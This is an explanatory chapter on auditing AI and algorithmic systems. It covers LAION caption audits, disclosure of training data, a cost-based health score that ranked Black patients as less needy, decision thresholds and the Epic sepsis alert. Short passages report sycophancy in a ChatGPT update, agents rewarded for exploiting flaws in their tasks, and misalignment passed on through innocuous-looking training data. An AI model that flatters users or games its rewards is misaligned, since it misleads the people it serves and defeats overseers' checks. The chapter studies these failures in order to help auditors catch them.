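Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu led two audits that looked at the captions. The earlier one, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), examined LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with about 414 million image-caption pairs. The team found that typing ordinary words such as "Asian" and "aunty" into LAION's search page brought up pornographic images.

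The search page used CLIP to choose its results, which might have skewed them, so the team downloaded the captions and links and counted directly. They treated seven words as signs of explicit content. Of 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a term for South Asians, 34% had one of these words in the caption or link. LAION's safety tag rated 79% of those entries as unlikely to be explicit.

The count is rough because the seven words included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses, and a filter that matched letters anywhere in a word would also find the "hot" in "photo". So LAION's tag was presumably right in some of these cases. The audit still gave good reason to distrust the tag, though Birhane and colleagues called for better methods than word matching.

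The second audit used a classifier and a much more careful sample. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to find out whether a larger collection contains proportionally more hate. They drew 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, 16 million in all. A language tool called pysentimiento gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it targeted a specific group, and that it was aggressive. The team then calculated a hate content rate:

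100 × (captions with any of the three scores above 0.5) / (captions sampled)

The rate was 0.298% of captions for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. With millions of captions, the 95% confidence intervals extend no more than 0.006 percentage points either side. The rate rises by about 12% even when measured from the top of the first interval to the bottom of the second.

Those intervals don't account for the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless caption in a thousand, false alarms would make up a third of the captions it flagged in LAION-400M. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how well the classifier handles different varieties of English. The comparison between the two collections is more trustworthy than either rate alone, because the same classifier scored both. However, its errors cancel out only if the collections contain similar kinds of text.

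Size may not be the cause of the increase. Between the two collections, LAION also lowered the minimum CLIP score for accepting a pair from 0.3 to 0.28, and it may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. An audit of the smaller collection alone would have underestimated the number of flagged captions in the larger one. Projecting the smaller collection's rate onto LAION-2B-en gives at most 7.1 million, while the direct sample implies at least 7.9 million.

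LAION's image-safety score does not assess captions, so filtering by it did not remove all the hateful text. Among the entries that pass LAION's recommended cut-off, 0.24% of captions still scored as hateful, and some extremely toxic captions accompanied inoffensive pictures. The team wanted to examine more of the images but lacked the computing resources, as LAION-2B-en alone takes up 6.2 terabytes.

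### What other developers disclose

All these audits were possible only because LAION had published its data. Thiel suspected that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot run the same search on a private dataset.

Few leading developers even describe their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. Twelve cover how a company acquired its data, such as its main licensed sources. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could reassemble it from the description.

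| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the average for data properties would be 8%. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI its single point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. The company did not disclose the size, languages or main sources of its o3 model's training data, or whether any third party had access to that data.

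Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes transparency as having declined in 2025. In the latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average total score fell from 58 to 41, but some of the fall comes from the test itself, which Wan and colleagues had made stricter, keeping only nine items unchanged. Companies also cooperated less, with the share that agreed to submit a report dropping from 74% to 30%.

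Models that anyone can download are not much better in this respect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Full disclosure is possible, though. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's data and training code. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from doing the same. Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) points out that laws in California and the European Union require only summaries. A summary of LAION-5B would not have revealed a thousand illegal links among billions.

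### Harmful data that looks harmless

Even an auditor with all the data can screen only for content that a person or a classifier would recognise as harmful. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. They found that misalignment, a tendency to act against the developer's intentions, can spread the same way. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

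## Objectives: a health-care score trained on cost and a chatbot trained on approval

A model trained on accurate records can still go wrong if its developers chose the wrong quantity for it to predict. Health systems across the United States used such a model to pick patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs accurately, and as a result it ranked Black patients below white patients who were less ill. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when it trained an update to ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers and the chatbot began to flatter users.

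### What training makes a model predict

If f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction from the inputs of record i, and yᵢ is the recorded target, training makes the average loss L over all n records as small as possible:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

When the target is an amount, such as next year's medical costs, developers often use the squared error, (y − f(x))². Suppose that three patients have identical inputs and went on to cost $2,000, $3,000 and $10,000. The model has to give all three the same prediction, c. For any group of m people with the same inputs and an average target of ȳ,

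sum of (yᵢ − c)² = sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)² + m(ȳ − c)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals ȳ. The best prediction for the three patients is therefore their average cost, $5,000. With the logarithmic loss that developers use for yes-or-no targets, the best prediction is likewise the share of people with those inputs whose target was "yes".

These formulas don't include the system's purpose. If a hospital wants to find ill patients but trains a model on costs, more data and better training only bring the predictions closer to average cost. Testing the model on held-out records doesn't reveal the mistake, because that test also compares predictions with costs.

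### A measure of need that was really cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, treated there between 2013 and 2015. The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the system prompted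 their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The team compared the two groups in several ways.

| Comparison | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, as a percentile | 52 | 50 |
| Average cost in the predicted year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the predicted year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

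An auditor who had only the scores and each patient's race would have found no sign of bias against Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the threshold selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. The impact ratio is 0.63, which under the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact on *white* patients. An auditor who also had the costs would have concluded that the scores were about equally accurate for both groups.

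The bias appeared only when the team compared patients' health. At the automatic threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Because the number of recorded conditions depends partly on who gets diagnosed, the team also looked at test results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

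Cost understated Black patients' needs because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Among those with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the gap, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices, but their data don't show how much each contributes.

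An example with invented numbers shows how training turns that gap into a lower rank. Patients A and B each have four chronic conditions, and A's are as severe as B's. A sees specialists regularly, while B lives far from a clinic and puts off appointments. In the past, patients with A's claims history cost an average of $10,000 in the next year, and patients with B's history cost $8,000. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts those averages. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, A gets a place and B does not.

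Raising B's prediction to $10,000, because B is as sick as A, would add $2,000², or 4 million, to the average squared error for patients like B, so training pushes the prediction back down. If each further condition adds $2,000 to the costs of patients like B, B would need a fifth condition to match A's score. The calculation doesn't use race, but if Black patients more often have histories like B's, they will have to be sicker to qualify.

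### Changing the target

To estimate the effect of this, the team simulated a programme in which equally ill patients had equal chances of selection. Starting at the threshold, they replaced healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

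The second figure measures the size of the gap, and a real model would probably not reach it. The simulation used patients' actual health in the predicted year, which nobody knows when selecting patients. It also added only Black patients from below the threshold, although some white patients there were presumably also sicker than those above it.

Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. The team trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. Each model predicted a different target, and none used race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

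| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best, by a modest margin, at predicting the outcome it was trained on. The model trained on chronic conditions found almost as much of the avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost, but the share of Black patients among the people it selected was nearly twice as high. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy could have chosen any of the three without noticing that they select quite different people.

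Obermeyer and colleagues grant that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme exists partly to save money. It was also normal in the industry: when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But these programmes save money by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, and they actually increase spending on primary care. Avoidable cost is therefore the better target even for a health system that cares only about its budget. (None of the three targets measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. The hospital simply assumed that the neediest would gain most.)

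Doctors' judgement did little to correct the ranking. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking people at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Filling the same number of places with the patients the new model predicted would be most ill would have given 29.2%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that kept the inputs and the training process but predicted an index of health and cost combined. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the prediction target was the main cause of the excess, because almost everything else stayed the same.

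If nobody has recorded a better target, leaving out some inputs can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when extra inputs make a model that trains on a proxy worse at predicting the true outcome. In terms of average squared error, the change is

V − 2C

V is how much the extra inputs spread out the predictions for people who are otherwise alike (the variance), and C is how closely those differences follow the true outcome (the covariance). Suppose adding last year's costs raises the predicted need of half of these people by one unit and lowers it by one unit for the rest, so V is 1. If their true need differs in the same direction by 0.3 units either way, C is 0.3 and the error grows by 0.4. If it differs by 0.8 units, C is 0.8 and the error shrinks by 0.6.

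They tested this on an artificial version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team had released. Both models predicted cost, but one used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, while the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. An auditor who cannot get a better target can still run this kind of test with even a small sample that includes the true outcome.

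Recorded illness is also a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured the gap between recorded and actual illness using UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had a reason to order a test. Of the participants whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. For anaemia, the figure was 62%.

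Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. When each model picked 10% of them, the models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range results than those trained on the blood tests. For anaemia, finding one case took 15 tests with the model trained on diagnoses, 11 with the model trained on blood tests, and 33 with random testing. A single blood result is not a diagnosis, but the gap was larger when they counted only more severe results.

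The choice of measure also changed which anaemia model ranked best. Of those the team compared, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia. An auditor cannot assume that diagnoses are always missing for the same groups. In this British sample, anaemia was more likely to be on record for non-white participants and for people from the most deprived areas. Missing diagnoses could therefore have distorted the American comparison in either direction, although the test results there show a difference in the same direction as the counts of conditions.

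### What the researchers had

The hospital study depended on having the tool's inputs, its scores, and the later health and costs of the same patients. The team used the inputs to train alternative models and the scores to compare Black and white patients whom the tool had scored the same. The later outcomes showed that the tool was accurate about cost but biased about health. The team also knew what the tool was trained to predict, which outsiders often have to guess.

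The researchers needed neither the tool's parameters nor the manufacturer's help for this analysis, and they contacted the manufacturer only after finishing it. Their data came from a hospital that used the tool. The journalists in Rotterdam, by contrast, had a working model but no data on outcomes. Outcome data matter more than access to the model when auditors are examining the training target, and a customer may be able to supply them when the developer will not.

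### How many false alarms a missed case is worth

A model trained to predict the right outcome still makes mistakes, and someone has to decide which mistakes are worse. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed case does five. If a person has probability p of being a case, not flagging them does 5p units of harm on average, and flagging them does 1 − p. Flagging therefore does less harm when p is above one in six. At exactly one in six, the two choices do equal harm. In a group of 60 people with that probability, ten are cases on average, so flagging everyone causes 50 false alarms, or 50 units of harm, and flagging no one misses ten cases, which is also 50 units.

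Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule. When correct decisions cost nothing, it reduces to

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is considered as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If it is considered ten times as bad, the threshold is 9%. Statistics cannot settle this ratio, because it expresses how much inconvenience or harm to people who are not cases is acceptable to find one more person who is.

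Developers often make this choice without noticing. The software library scikit-learn uses a threshold of 50% by default, so anyone who keeps it in effect treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Its tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses a loan example in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. A comment in the code gives the ideal threshold as one in five and cites Elkan, but Elkan's formula gives one in six. An applicant with an 18% risk of default would get the loan under the comment's threshold but not under Elkan's.

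The rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. The tutorial's code searched for the threshold with the lowest cost and chose 0.02, which cut the total cost on the test data from 232 units to 134. That threshold is far below one in six, which suggests that the model's probabilities were badly off. An auditor therefore checks whether about 17% of the people with a predicted probability of 17% turn out to be cases.

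Developers can multiply the loss for missed cases by five during training instead of lowering the threshold. A person whose true probability is one in six then gets a score of 0.5, so the usual threshold of 0.5 gives the right decision, although the score is no longer a probability. Developers can easily do both by accident. With a fivefold weight in the loss and a threshold of one in six, the system flags anyone whose true probability is above one in 26, as if a missed case were 25 times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and weighting missed cases more heavily only when making the decision, which also makes an auditor's work easier.

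Berk and colleagues built a model to forecast which people supervised by Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department would commit or attempt murder. The department deliberately counted a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, it reasoned that a killing is worse than supervising someone more closely than they need.

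A critical letter, *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), applied the department's ratio, which counts each missed case as ten false alarms, to the model's published results. Among 33,190 test records with 348 positive cases, the model missed 198 and raised 2,193 false alarms, for a total of 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173 units. By the department's own ratio, it would have done better without the model, because flagging nobody would have missed all 348 cases for a total of 3,480 units.

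The letter suggests that the ratio may have been too low, since the model would break even at 15 to one. That seems likely if a false alarm means only closer supervision. But the letter describes a false alarm as holding someone in prison unnecessarily, and even ten to one might be too high for that harm. A ratio is hard to judge until someone has written down what will happen to the people the system flags.

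### A chatbot trained partly on approval

Choosing reward signals for a chatbot raises the same problem as choosing a target. The model writes answers to a prompt, and training makes the ones that score high more likely. OpenAI combines several weighted signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model too agreeable. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

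The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

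A new signal can do this even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose that the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, so training favours candour. Ratings give the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If developers add the ratings with the same weight as the primary signal, the totals are 1.2 and 1.4, and training now favours flattery. The switch happens at any weight above 0.6. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its scores or weights.)

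OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The company ran the model on standard sets of questions, including some about its behaviour, and gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the company had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval. The actuaries made the same mistake when they used cost to judge tools that predict cost.

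OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none specifically reported sycophancy. The company relied on the good figures over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour and personality problems, even when the figures look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to change its training methods.

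The explanation is plausible, but it rests on less evidence than the hospital study. It is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the problem. An auditor with access to the training system could test the explanation by repeating the update with and without the ratings and comparing the answers to the same prompts. That would separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, much as the manufacturer did when it replaced only the target.

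A faulty training task can also reward the wrong behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that some tasks had rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem as intended.

### Questions to ask about an objective

An auditor can begin by comparing the developers' statement of purpose with the code that defines the target or reward. To find out who loses out where the two differ, the auditor needs a second measurement of what the system is supposed to find or do, at least for a sample. It might be a blood test, a benefit file that a caseworker has rechecked, or an expert's opinion of a chatbot's answers. The auditor then looks for cases that are equal on this measurement but have different recorded targets, and checks which groups they come from.

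Retraining the model on each candidate target shows most clearly whether another reasonable target would select different people, and it may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the three hospital targets using 1,024 records, about 3% of those available.

The auditor also checks whether the developers evaluated the model on the same quantity it was trained on. If they did, good results are little evidence that the quantity was the right one. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) argues that a justified decision requires people to examine the target, the evidence for it and the system's purpose together, which is hard when separate teams handle each.

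The auditor should ask who chose the error weights, what they assumed would happen to people flagged by mistake, and whether the threshold in the live code matches those weights. The auditor should also calculate whether, at those weights, the model does better than flagging nobody or everybody.

To audit a reward signal, the auditor reads the answers or solutions that earned the highest rewards in training and checks whether a person who knows the task would also rate them highly. If several signals contribute to the reward, the auditor recalculates the ranking with one signal left out at a time to see which of them determines the outcome.

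## Evaluation metrics: the Epic sepsis alert

Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, which supplies their electronic records, to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three people who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its information sheet, but researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 when they tested it on patients in their hospital.

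### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model, a logistic regression, had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the team compared those scores with what later happened to the patients. Like the researchers who studied the health-care score, they used records from an Epic customer.

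Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, was therefore 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly left alone, was 83%. For 1,000 stays, those rates give roughly these numbers:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
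|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

About one alert in eight is correct. It is easy to pick a more flattering number from the same table. Of the patients with no alert, 94% did not develop sepsis, but that is only slightly higher than the 93% among all patients. The model classifies 795 out of 1,000 patients correctly, fewer than the 930 it would get right if it never raised an alert.

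An auditor can divide recall by the false-positive rate to find how much an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis, whatever the odds were before. Here the result is 0.33/0.17, or 1.9. With sepsis in 7% of stays, an alert raises the odds from 70/930 to about 0.15, a probability of 13%. On a ward where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same alert would raise the probability to about 4%, and staff would check 26 patients to find one case. Hospitals differ on how many false alarms they will accept, but one earlier proposal called for 60% of alerts to be correct. To meet that target at the same recall and a 7% sepsis rate, false alarms would have to fall from 158 to about 15 per 1,000 stays.

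The team also checked whether the alerts would have helped doctors who were slow to act. Of the patients whom the model flagged correctly, 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic cited these patients in its defence, because the model would probably have caught people "who otherwise might have been missed". That is a benefit, but staff would have had to respond to 38 flagged stays for each such patient. The model also missed most of the patients it was supposed to help with. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the 1,709 missed patients got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 whom the model missed and doctors were slow to treat.

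Epic also objected that the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also catch fewer than a third of the cases. The hospital's committee had chosen 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The objection also doesn't apply to the AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

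The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came mostly from how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The company had measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

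### Alerts after the doctor has acted

An alert is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance came from alerts that came after a doctor already suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated any of four orders as a sign of suspicion: antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

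For each stay, the team took the model's highest score before a cut-off, and then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The top row, which looks excellent, includes scores from after the patient was already septic. The 5% precision in the bottom row is about what staff would get by picking patients at random, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

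One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the alert goes to the doctor who already suspected it. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. It is harder to spot than the usual kind because the order is already in the record when the model calculates the score.

Doctors' orders don't explain the whole drop. The team also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder, and that may account for more than half of the Epic model's drop. Taking the highest score per stay probably lowered the Epic model's final AUC, 0.47, further. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about 5 hours after admission, while half of the others stayed for more than 86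 hours and so had many more chances of a high score. The 0.47 therefore doesn't prove that the model ranks patients worse than chance would, but nothing in the bottom row suggests that it was helping doctors notice sepsis.

Epic responded by telling Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the model had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Patients' outcomes matter most, and even a mediocre model could improve them if it makes staff more alert. But the 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after one health system switched on the alerts, and it identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff who are watching for sepsis also record more mild cases, the death rate per recorded case falls even if no lives are saved.

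### The revised model

Epic started work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when Epic developed the first version. The new model uses gradient-boosted trees, like Rotterdam's, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the original.

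In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems, each of which had retrained it. To make the sites comparable, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
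| AUC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors' first order as well | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the original on the same patients at every site, and its AUC barely fell when the team excluded scores generated after the doctors' first orders. However, a threshold that works in one hospital may be badly wrong in another, and most alerts are still false. In Michigan, recall rose from 33% in 2021 to 60%, while specificity stayed at 83%. Precision hardly changed because sepsis was rarer among the patients in the new test.

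The last row of the table concerns excluded patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the team left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

Part of the rise from 0.63 to between 0.82 and 0.92 reflects changes in the test rather than a better model. In the 2026 test, the *original* model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the site. The definition of sepsis had changed, and the patients now included people treated in the emergency department and sent home, most of whom are easy to rank as low-risk. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of including such patients at Mass General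 Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The new model's AUC was 0.89 for all 198,494 visits and stays, two-thirds of which ended in the emergency department, but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

In the same study, Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not drop significantly when they counted only scores from before doctors acted. This is true for antibiotics and blood cultures, but when they cut off the scores at the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, so the cut-off may also have changed which patients were in the comparison.

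Older results still hurt the model's reputation. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, again below Epic's own figures. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. That is a fair point about the new version, but the results still matter for hospitals running the old one.

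### Which patients have sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so every evaluation depends on a definition. Dutta's team evaluated the same model on the same patients under three definitions and got three different AUCs, any of which a vendor could truthfully advertise. The AUC was 0.94 with SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, which Epic had used to train the model, and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition.

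The sepsis definition with the highest AUC did not have the highest share of correct alerts. 2,366 cases met the SEP-1 definition and 5,832 met Sepsis-3. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 6.8% of alerts were correct under SEP-1 and 11.4% under Sepsis-3. The AUC does not account for how rare cases are, which affects what share of the alerts a nurse answers are correct.

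Sepsis-3 is also a flawed yardstick because, in these studies, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. If nobody recognises and treats the sepsis, the case isn't counted, and the model isn't penalised for missing it. An alert can also lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. If the patient's organ function is also worsening, the patient then meets the definition, and the alert is counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, because the new model's alerts were live during their test. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta's team avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians.

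The definition also fixes the moment from which researchers measure the warning time. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, the new model's correct alerts typically came 1.9 hours before that onset. If the survey is a good guide, many of them arrived about five hours after a doctor with the same information would have begun treatment. (Eight written cases are not many, and it is easier to spot sepsis in a case chosen for a sepsis survey than on a busy ward.)

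### Counting stays or counting alerts

Suppose a patient becomes septic 60 hours after arriving, and the model raises alerts at hours 2, 20 and 55. Evaluators who score each hospital stay once would count one success, while those who score each alert, and require sepsis to follow within eight hours, would count one success and two false alarms.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used both methods to test the new model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston. When they counted by stay, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then went through the stays hour by hour, took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for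 every true one.

Part of the reason is that half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, before they had much chance to trigger a false alarm. In the earlier Michigan study, by contrast, patients without sepsis stayed for days, so taking the highest score per stay probably counted against the model. The hourly method compares only patients who are in hospital at the same point in their stay, which is a harder test and closer to what staff face on a ward.

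The time window matters just as much. In the four-site study, staff would have had to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who became septic at any later point in the stay, 21 to 35 to find one who became septic within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 to find one who became septic within four hours. The alerts and the threshold are the same in all three counts. For the original model in Michigan, the four-hour figure was 109. An auditor should choose the unit and the window to match what the hospital does with an alert. Counting stays is reasonable if a nurse adds the patient to a watch list for the rest of the stay, but not if someone has to come to the bedside for every alert.

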